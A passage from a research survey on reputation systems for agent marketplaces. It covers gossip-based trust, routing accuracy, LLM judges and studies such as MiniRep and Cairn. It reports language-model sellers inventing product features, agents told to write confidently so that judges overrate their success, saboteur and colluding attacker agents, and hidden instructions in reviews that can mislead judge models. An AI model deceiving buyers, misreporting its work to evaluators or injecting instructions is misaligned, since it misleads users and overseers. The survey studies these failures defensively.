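If each agent hands out 100 jobs, the number of known witnesses in a large population is about 100² divided by the number of agents. It falls to about one when the population reaches 10,000, the square of the number of jobs each agent hands out. Longer chains of referrals reach more witnesses, but the testimony becomes less certain with each link. A shared record keeps about the same number of reports per agent as the population grows, because every new agent also brings new jobs.

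Real markets are similarly sparse. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 eBay sellers for five months in 1999. The sellers sold 168,680 items to 121,564 buyers, and 89% of the pairs that traded did so only once. Repeat purchases made up 17.9% of sales, but most came within days of the first purchase, probably before the buyer had received the first item. The average buyer had made 1.4 purchases from these sellers, while the average seller had made 169 sales, so a shared record contained far more evidence than the average buyer's memory.

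*One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues) found the same pattern in a study of over 14 million peers on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In August 2007, 91.5% of the pairs that met while sharing one file never met over another, even assuming that no peer ever left. If peers stayed for only eight hours, fewer than 1% of pairs would have met again.

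Piatek and colleagues pass testimony through at most one intermediary, because 97% of the peers were connected directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers. Most peers met only a few hundred others, so two peers would rarely have shared a contact if they had met at random among millions. With one intermediary, someone can probably testify about a stranger, though that witness may have seen only one transfer. Relying on a few thousand peers also makes them targets for bribery.

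Agents can also keep their own experience useful by dealing mostly within small groups. Suppose the 1,000 agents form groups of 20, and each gives 80 of its 100 jobs to its own group. Each agent then hires every other member about four times, which is enough to spot a partner that usually fails. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 19 partners averages 0.95 and the best of 999 averages 0.999, so an agent loses little by staying in its group. Rare skills are an exception, because if one agent in 200 can do a certain job, only about 9% of agents have such a partner in their group.

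### Overhead rises

The following table gives the overhead of one choice among ten candidates in the same population of 1,000.

| Evidence | Messages | Storage | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0 | Up to 100 pairs of counts per agent | 10 beta scores |
| Witnesses | Up to 1,240 | The same, plus a record of each witness's honesty | Up to 620 reports to weigh and add |
| Shared score, kept centrally | 3 | 100,000 ratings and 1,000 scores in one place | About 1,000 multiplications |

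The entries for witnesses assume FIRE's referral search, which sends up to 62 questions for each candidate and gets as many replies. With a central record, the agent requests the ten scores, receives them, and later reports how the job went. The calculation assumes the centre reruns EigenTrust after every 1,000 jobs. About 95,000 pairs of agents have ratings, and each of the ten rounds takes one multiplication per pair, for a total of roughly a million.

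With ten times as many agents, the only change for an agent that uses its own experience is that its evidence covers a smaller share of the candidates. The witness search is still limited to 62 questions, so it finds fewer witnesses. If agents name other agents at random, 62 questions reach about six witnesses in a population of 1,000 and fewer than one in a population of 10,000. Finding six in the larger population would take about 600 questions per candidate. Agents that know where to send the question will do better. The central store grows to a million ratings, which is still small for a computer. Its work per choice stays the same if it recalculates after every 10,000 jobs.

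Messages are therefore the main expense. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, a full witness search adds $1.24 to every job, so it isn't worth doing for a one-dollar job. A central record has the lowest overhead for a large population, but someone has to run it.

### Shared scores without a centre

The simplest decentralized approach is to broadcast. *Gossip-based Reputation Aggregation for Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Zhou and Hwang, 2007) describes an earlier system, TrustMe, in which peers broadcast both their questions and their ratings. Among 1,000 agents, each broadcast must reach 999 others.

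PowerTrust, which Zhou and Hwang also introduced in 2007, avoids this with a distributed hash table, a scheme that assigns each piece of data to a particular peer so that others can look it up directly. Its calculation resembles EigenTrust's, but it uses "power nodes", the few agents with the highest scores, instead of agents the designers trust from the start. It picks the power nodes again after each calculation.

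Zhou and Hwang report a proof that the calculation takes at most log δ / log b cycles. Here δ is the error at which the calculation stops, and b is the share of the error that can remain after each cycle, which depends on the ratings. If 15% of the trust returns to the power nodes each cycle, b is at most 0.85, so 43 cycles are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth, however many agents there are. But the ratings alone decide who becomes a power node, so Cheng and Friedman's proof applies, and an attacker that copies the whole pattern of ratings gets power nodes of its own.

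GossipTrust, the system in the gossip paper, needs no hash table. To calculate a new score for agent j, it works as follows:

1. Every agent multiplies its rating of j, scaled as in EigenTrust, by its own current score. The result is its x. Agent j also starts with a weight w of 1, and everyone else with a weight of 0.
2. Each agent keeps half of its x and w and sends the other half to a random agent.
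3. Each agent adds up what it has kept and received, and returns to step 2 until its ratio x/w stops changing.

The x values always add up to j's new score and the weights to 1, because halving them and passing them on doesn't change the totals. As both spread through the network, every agent's ratio of x to weight approaches the new score.

In Zhou and Hwang's example, agents 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and they give agent 2 ratings of 0.2, 0 and 0.6. Agent 2's new score should be the sum of these ratings weighted by the raters' scores, which is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2.

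| Step | Agent 1 (x, w) | Agent 2 (x, w) | Agent 3 (x, w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.10, 0 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 | 0.10, 0 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.25 |

After two steps, all three ratios are 0.2. The random choices were lucky here, and larger networks need more steps. The agents actually exchange whole lists, so they calculate everyone's score at once.

In Zhou and Hwang's simulations with 1,000 agents, the recommended setting took 15 cycles of 28 steps each, and the final list of scores differed from the correct one by 0.00073. A looser setting took 5 cycles of 22 steps each, but the difference was five times as large. They also simulated 100 and 10,000 agents and found that, with a strict stopping rule, the number of steps hardly depended on the size of the network.

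The main overhead comes from the lists agents send, which get longer as the network grows, and the number of steps doesn't reflect this. At the recommended setting, one update takes 15 × 28 = 420 steps. Zhou and Hwang update the scores after every 1,000 requests, so with 1,000 agents, each choice of partner takes 420 messages of up to 1,000 entries each. At 12 bytes per entry and without compression, every agent sends about 5 MB per update. In a network the size of the ERC-8004 registries, each agent would send nearly 900 MB per update, even if the number of steps stayed the same. Total traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

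The simulations also provide little evidence of how well GossipTrust chooses partners. With 20% malicious peers, about 80% of downloads succeeded, many more than when users chose at random. But the simulation set each peer's rate of fake files according to its reputation score, so choosing peers with high scores was bound to help. The attackers in these tests gave false ratings and supplied bad files, but an agent could also increase the x values it passes on, which would distort the total for everyone.

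### The right candidate is harder to find

Even with enough evidence, an agent may overlook the right candidate in a long list. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* measured this effect in a catalogue of 110 agents with 584 tools, taken from a working office assistant. Three language models had to pick tools for requests that did not name one, such as emailing the team about a deadline. Precision is the share of the chosen tools that were right, recall is the share of the right tools that the model chose, and F1 combines the two. For GPT-5.4, the results were:

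| Agents | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| 60 | 57.8% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 58.9% |
| 110 | 60.2% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 52.5% |

As the number of agents grew from 10 to 110, F1 fell by 16 to 23 points across the three models, mostly because the models missed suitable tools. When a request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% however many agents there were.

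The fall in recall overstates the harm to an agent that needs only one partner. As the catalogue grew, the average number of right tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. Recall would have fallen from roughly 60% to 30% even for a router that always picked one right tool and no wrong ones. The loss of precision is more worrying, since extra right tools cannot explain it. With all 110 agents, GPT-5.4 also failed to pick any right tool for 31% of requests.

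Giving the language model a shortlist raised the share of requests that got at least one right tool from 69% to 80%. An embedding model first found the 20 tools whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the request, and the language model chose among those. The router's misses fell from 31% to 10% of requests, but the shortlist left out every right tool for another 9%. Much of the improvement came from wrongly choosing general-purpose agents less often, in 4% of choices instead of 19%. A shortlist based on matching keywords was worse than none, with an F1 of 32.8%, because similar office tools have similar vocabulary.

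The gains were at least as large on 1,435 real requests, where the embedding shortlist raised the three models' F1 from 28–36% with the full catalogue to 44–46%.

This router uses descriptions of agents, not records of their past performance, so the study doesn't show how well reputation works among 110 agents. But a bad shortlist would limit a reputation system too. If the shortlist leaves out every suitable candidate for 9% of tasks, even perfect reputation scores cannot find a good partner for more than 91% of them. A reputation system can avoid the router's own misses, because ordinary code can sort a thousand scores without overlooking any.

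Sorting scores has a different problem, because a longer list contains more candidates that scored well by luck. Suppose one candidate succeeds 90% of the time and the others 80%, each has done ten jobs, and the agent hires whichever has the most successes. It picks the best candidate 73% of the time from a list of two, 27% from a list of ten and only 3% from a list of 100. To pick the best of 100 candidates 95% of the time, the agent would need roughly 250 outcomes for each, compared with 68 each when there are two. That is about 25,000 outcomes in total, which few agents could collect alone. Picking the wrong candidate is a small mistake, though, since it lowers the chance of success on each job only from 90% to 80%.

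### Work concentrates on a few candidates

When agents rely on their own experience, they choose different partners because their past results differ by chance. When they all choose the candidate with the highest shared score, they crowd onto one candidate, as in EigenTrust's simulations. In the standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and job lengths, a candidate that is busy half the time takes on average two job-lengths to return a result, including the wait, while one that is busy 95% of the time takes 20. An agent in a hurry may then do better with a slightly worse candidate that is free.

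Concentration does less harm if the popular candidates can handle more work. In BitTorrent, the top 10% of peers had 80% of the upload capacity. Designers can also account for capacity directly. Huang's *A Peer-to-Peer Reputation Evaluation System* combines the reputation of the peer requesting a file with the provider's bandwidth, partly to avoid overloading the main providers.

*DART* includes workload in the choice of partner. An agent's suitability for a task is

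λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L,

where M is how well its skills match the task, ρ is its reputation, and L is its workload as a share of its capacity. The three weights add up to 1. Suppose they are equal, and two agents both match the task at 0.9. One has a reputation of 0.9 and is 80% busy, which gives a suitability of 0.30. The other has a reputation of 0.7 and is 20% busy, which gives 0.44, so it ranks first.

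The printed algorithm then draws an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each suitability. In the example, the second agent gets the job only 53% of the time. Suitabilities can differ by at most 1, so the best agent is never more than 2.7 times as likely to get a job as the worst. Among 19 agents, a perfect one would get at most 13% of the work, even if the rest were useless. Among 1,000, it would get under 0.3%. This rule prevents overload but makes little use of reputation, and less as the population grows. (Elsewhere, the paper states that the most suitable agent gets the task, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.)

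The experiments had 19 agents and 150 rounds of tasks, with five runs of each version. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Version | Success rate | Retry rate | Allocation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills only | 89.1% ± 2.1 | 0.35 | 1.17 s |
| With reputation | 90.4% ± 1.9 | 0.31 | 1.16 s |
| With reputation and workload | 90.9% ± 3.1 | 0.30 | 1.15 s |
| Full system, with incentives and anomaly detection | 93.3% ± 2.3 | 0.23 | 1.12 s |

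Adding workload raised the success rate by half a point, or less than one task in 150, which could easily be chance. The 1.3-point gain from reputation could easily be chance too. Only the full system was clearly better than matching on skills alone. Workload probably couldn't affect the results much in this test, because each round appears to finish before the next begins, leaving hardly any time for queues to form. The ablation also gives no figure for how evenly each version divided the work.

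### Most tests with language-model agents are small

The older simulations could include thousands of agents because each agent was only a few numbers. Language-model agents have to carry out each job, and giving 1,000 of them 68 trial jobs each would take 68,000 runs. The main tests of reputation among them are therefore much smaller. RAPS went up to 20 agents, DRF had pools of at most 18, and *DART* used 22 when it added three attackers to its 19 honest agents. With so few candidates, an agent can soon gather evidence about all of them, so these tests barely cover cases where evidence is scarce and the list of candidates is long.

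Larger pools can also make a selection method look better than it is, as they may have done for DRF. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on 18 language models and found that smaller models solved many questions that the largest got wrong. Always using the largest model gave an average score of 38.7. A router that always used the model with the best record in earlier comparisons scored 44.7, and the best router that chose separately for each question scored 45.5. Adding even a small model to a pool can therefore raise the score a good router could achieve.

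Suppose candidates' success rates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. A random choice averages 0.70 whatever the size of the pool, but the best of six candidates averages 0.84 and the best of 18 averages 0.88. A system that achieves 0.80 with six candidates and 0.82 with 18 has become slightly worse at choosing, even though its success rate has risen, because its share of the possible gain over random choice has fallen from 70% to 67%.

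Researchers can separate the two effects by enlarging the pool with copies. If they run each of six agents under three identities with separate records, the system has 18 candidates to evaluate, but the best is no better than before. Any change in accuracy then comes from how well the system chooses.

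## Whether language-model agents rate well and act on ratings

Most older trust models assume that the choosing agent can easily tell whether a job succeeded and that better scores lead to better choices. Both assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents, because much of their work is text whose faults are hard to spot, another language model often does the rating, and the agent that receives a score may ignore it.

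### How a model turns work into evidence

A rating model reads an answer or a transcript and outputs a verdict, score or count that code can add to a record. The watchdog in RAPS gives a pass or fail verdict, and agents in DRF score one another's solutions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the agent reads the public transcript after each negotiation and counts positive and negative events for every other party. A positive event is accepting an offer that meets the party's own stated conditions, and a negative event is switching to a different demand without explanation once someone offers the option the party demanded. Firmness and politeness count as neither. The agent must cite the rounds that support its counts.

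Without fixed criteria, a rating can depend on the rater's own role. Some agents in the study had instructions to bargain hard, and others to seek agreement. When agents running Grok 4.1 Fast chose their own criteria and had guidance on using trust, the hard bargainers gave a secret saboteur an average trust of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the others. The hard bargainers often took the saboteur's constant refusals as a sign of reliability. When ratings were based on event counts, the average difference between the two roles was at most 0.06.

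### Shared errors and persuasion

Asking several models to rate the same work helps less than asking independent raters would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

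Using better or more varied judges may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different type of judge.

A judge can also share errors with the agent it rates. Suppose each would answer 20% of questions wrongly, and the judge approves any mistake it would have made itself. If their errors are independent, the judge approves at most 20% of the candidate's wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.39, it could approve up to 51%.

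Confident writing can mislead judges too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents with nearly the same true success rate, one of which had instructions to write confidently and play down problems. Two judge models, which also saw the agents' actions and screenshots, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points. An error of that size would rank the agent above a rival whose true success rate was 15 points higher, and collecting more ratings from the same judges wouldn't correct the error.

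*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists further biases, such as sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and accounts for the judge's error rates in the estimate. Suppose tests on known examples show that a judge approves 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. If it approves 78% of a candidate's jobs, the candidate's true success rate is about (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.80. This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every candidate, which would be false if a candidate were persuasive enough to win approval for bad work more often.

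### MiniRep

An agent with an excellent record can begin to cheat at any time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, therefore combine each agent's record with a check of its current answer. Their system works on questions that several agents answer at once:

1. Estimate the quality q of each answer, from 0 to 1. A small language model trained to recognise correct answers normally has three quarters of the weight, and agreement among the agents has the rest. Bad formatting lowers q by up to a quarter.
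2. Look for signs of an attack, such as a false claim that other agents agree. Flag at most three answers in ten.
3. Multiply each agent's historical weight by exp(3(q − m) − 8r), where m is the median quality and r is the estimated risk. For a flagged answer, r is at least 0.9, and the weight falls by a further factor of 100.
4. Limit the combined weight of agents that run the same model. Three equal copies get 1.11 votes between them.
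5. Select seven of the ten agents and combine their answers by weight.
6. Update the agents' records.

An answer whose quality is 0.2 above the median nearly doubles its agent's weight, while a flag reduces the weight more than 100,000-fold.

The long-term quality L starts at 0.30. After n earlier answers, the update is

L ← ((12 + n)L + q) / (13 + n),

which is an average that includes twelve imaginary answers of quality 0.30. A separate recent score moves 30% of the way towards q if q is lower, but only 8% if q is higher. After 60 answers of quality 0.9, an agent has a long-term score of 0.80 and a recent score of 0.90. One answer of quality 0.1 lowers these to 0.79 and 0.66, and the recent score then takes 19 good answers to get back to 0.85.

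The historical weight rises steeply with an agent's long-term scores for quality and correctness. An agent with 0.8 on both has about three times the weight of one with 0.7 on both. The weight falls if recent scores drop below long-term ones, and a flag brings a penalty for at least three tasks. These calculations don't use the correct answers, so the records depend on how well the small model judges.

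Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. There were seven attacks. In three of them the attackers colluded on a wrong answer, and in two they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking. In the last two, they changed one arithmetic operation or one boundary value in an honest answer. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

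| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten agents | 59.3 | 43.8 |
| Majority of seven random agents | 56.3 | 43.5 |
| Seven agents with the best beta scores | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 |

Choosing by beta score raised accuracy by 11 points over choosing at random when there were attackers, but was no better than random without them. MiniRep beat the best of seven other methods by about 7.5 points in both conditions, so its lead probably comes more from checking current answers before the vote than from resisting attackers. The other methods received the small model's assessments only after the vote, to update their records. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without its records, so it is unknown how much reputation contributes.

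MiniRep's gains did not extend to programming problems, where it was 1.8 points behind the best other method without attackers and 0.2 points ahead with them. On mathematics with attackers, it did no better than the beta score when most of the agents were weak. Its alarm flagged only about 35% of malicious answers in mathematics and 10% in programming.

Zhang and colleagues report no figures for tokens, time or money. Scoring probably takes little compute, since it needs only ten runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a tiny neural network. Having ten agents do every task takes the most compute, and an agent that hires a single partner avoids this.

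### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Accurate scores are useful only if agents act on them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. A deal needs four votes, and one party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The same parties play 20 games in a row and carry only their trust scores from one game to the next. Each game has at least seven possible deals that would satisfy all four honest parties, whose votes are enough to pass any of them.

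The study compares three ways of forming trust. In the first, the model counts events and code computes a beta score. The events from each game together count as one outcome, so three positive events and one negative event add 0.75 positive and 0.25 negative to the record. In the second, the model calculates five measures of obstruction, chooses their weights and updates the score itself. In the third, it also chooses the criteria.

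An agent detects the saboteur if it trusts that party less than each of the three other honest parties, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. With two hard bargainers among the honest parties, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Model counts events, code computes the score | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Model applies the five measures | 74–77% | 96–97% |
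| Model chooses its own criteria | 98% | 75–89% |

Counting events was never the best method for either model, but it was the only one that worked well for both. Even so, it detected the saboteur only 74–82% of the time when Grok ran without step-by-step reasoning. The methods use different evidence and discount older evidence at different rates, so the comparison cannot show whether doing the arithmetic in code caused the difference in results.

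Detecting the saboteur did not reliably lead to more deals. The next table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Some agents received only their scores, while others also received instructions on using them when proposing and voting.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Code computes: scores only | Code computes: with instructions | Own criteria: scores only | Own criteria: with instructions |
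|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini, one | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Grok, two | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Grok, one | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 |

Scores alone never raised the agreement rate by more than chance could explain. When scores came with instructions, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 points higher than without scores. Beta scores computed by code did about as well as trust estimated by the model itself.

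To find out why the instructions helped, the researchers gave Grok the instructions along with the trust scores from the games without instructions. In games with one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points, almost as much as when agents also formed their trust under instructions, so the original scores were already good enough. But the instructions may also have helped in other ways. With random scores and the same instructions, 55.5% of these games ended in agreement, 10 points more than without scores, although this difference could be due to chance.

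In many failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that all the honest parties could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. This happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers. The rules allow one rejection, so if the saboteur always rejects, a single honest party can block the deal by rejecting it too. The bargainers who blocked these deals usually knew whom to distrust but almost never concluded that their own vote was decisive. Some even assumed the deal would fail whatever they did.

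The hard bargainers had instructions to hold out for better offers, which partly explains their refusals. The parties also couldn't choose whom to negotiate with. When an agent only needs to choose a partner, code can pick the candidate with the highest score, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the agent's language model acts on the scores.

### Making dishonesty expensive

A reputation can also change how candidates behave, provided they respond to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market where language models write product listings. Even with instructions to be honest, the models invented product features in 63–80% of listings under competitive pressure. Buyers running language models didn't resist. Between an honest listing and one with added false features, they chose the false one at least 80% of the time. (They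 had no way to check, so the longer list was a reasonable choice if they believed the sellers.)

The platform sees only complaints, some from buyers who were satisfied and complained by mistake. It lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate and τ is the rate the platform forgives. To set τ, the platform looks at the sellers with the fewest complaints, assumes that theirs are mistakes, and adds a margin. In the simulation τ was about 0.075. The factor with λ makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers are less likely to question their claims. With λ = 3.6 and c = 1, a complaint rate of 0.175 lowers a top reputation by 0.46, but a reputation of 0.2 by only 0.17.

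The platform never checks products, but it needs some assumptions about honesty. The value of λ comes from an assumed model of how buyers' scrutiny declines, because the decline cannot be inferred from complaints alone. The method for setting τ works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If the best sellers lied enough to have a complaint rate of 0.10, a platform using a 50% margin would tolerate rates up to 0.15. This might well happen in a market full of the models in this study.

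Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under an ordinary beta reputation and 91% under a flat penalty. However, the penalty alone hardly changed how much sellers lied. They lied less when, each time their score fell, they also received a short note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider their recent behaviour. The note didn't mention honesty. A neutral note sent at the same moments had almost no effect.

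With the penalty, the note and a memory of past drops in score, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 percentage points to 16% for Gemma 3 27B and by 62 points to 20% for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that lied most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the memory, sellers went back to lying when their reputation recovered. Explaining the penalty in every prompt left around half of the added claims false, although the sellers often wrote that they should correct themselves.

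A real seller's owner controls its prompt and could leave out the note. The penalty would still protect buyers, because sellers with low reputations sell less, but it might not make sellers honest. The simulated complaints were also sincere, if sometimes mistaken, so the results don't show what would happen if rivals filed deliberately false ones.

### Reputation as written memory

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the reasons for ratings as well as the scores, because an agent can't learn from a score of 0.8 why a candidate fails. In the proposed system, Cairn, agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1 and can include a written explanation, the task, the type of failure, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and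 token use. An agent can then describe its task and search the explanations for candidates that did similar work.

Cairn still calculates a beta score, with evidence losing half its weight every three days. It then moves the score towards 0.5, more strongly when less evidence remains. A tool with nine successes and one failure, all from today, scores 0.76, which falls to 0.68 after three days without new ratings. One rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

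Chard and colleagues tested the search with 894 past tasks and 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source that the agent had used came first 36% of the time and in the top five 65% of the time. When it had mostly bad ratings, it came in the top five only 34% of the time, because descriptions of failures resemble a new task less than descriptions of successes do. So if the search returns no warnings about a tool, an agent can't assume that the tool is safe. The test doesn't show whether reading the explanations leads to better choices than looking at scores.

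The explanations take more tokens to write and read than scores do. Chard and colleagues argue that a small model can write a rating at negligible cost compared with the job itself, but they give no measurements. Reading may cost more. If each explanation is 100 tokens long, reading five for each of ten candidates adds 5,000 tokens to a decision, while reading ten scores adds perhaps 100.

Manipulators can also exploit written explanations. Cairn's formula limits how far one false rating can move a score, but nothing similar limits how much a persuasive review can sway the model that reads it. A review could also contain hidden instructions. So can the work being rated, which then scores zero under Cairn's rating guidelines. But the judge has to read the text to apply this rule, and short phrases can mislead judges.

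In a field test, a judge model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and flagged 18 attempts to inject instructions. Its ratings barely correlated with the agents' popularity. A second model's ratings of 3,306 comments correlated at 0.85 with the first model's, but the two models may make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right.

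The scores are also open to familiar attacks such as false accusations. In simulations, these did little harm while the accusers were a minority, but as the accusers approached half of the agents, nearly all honest agents ended up with bad scores. Using the scores strictly also reduced the evidence behind them. The system identified almost all liars when agents chose candidates with probability proportional to their scores, but hardly any when agents hired only candidates above a cut-off.
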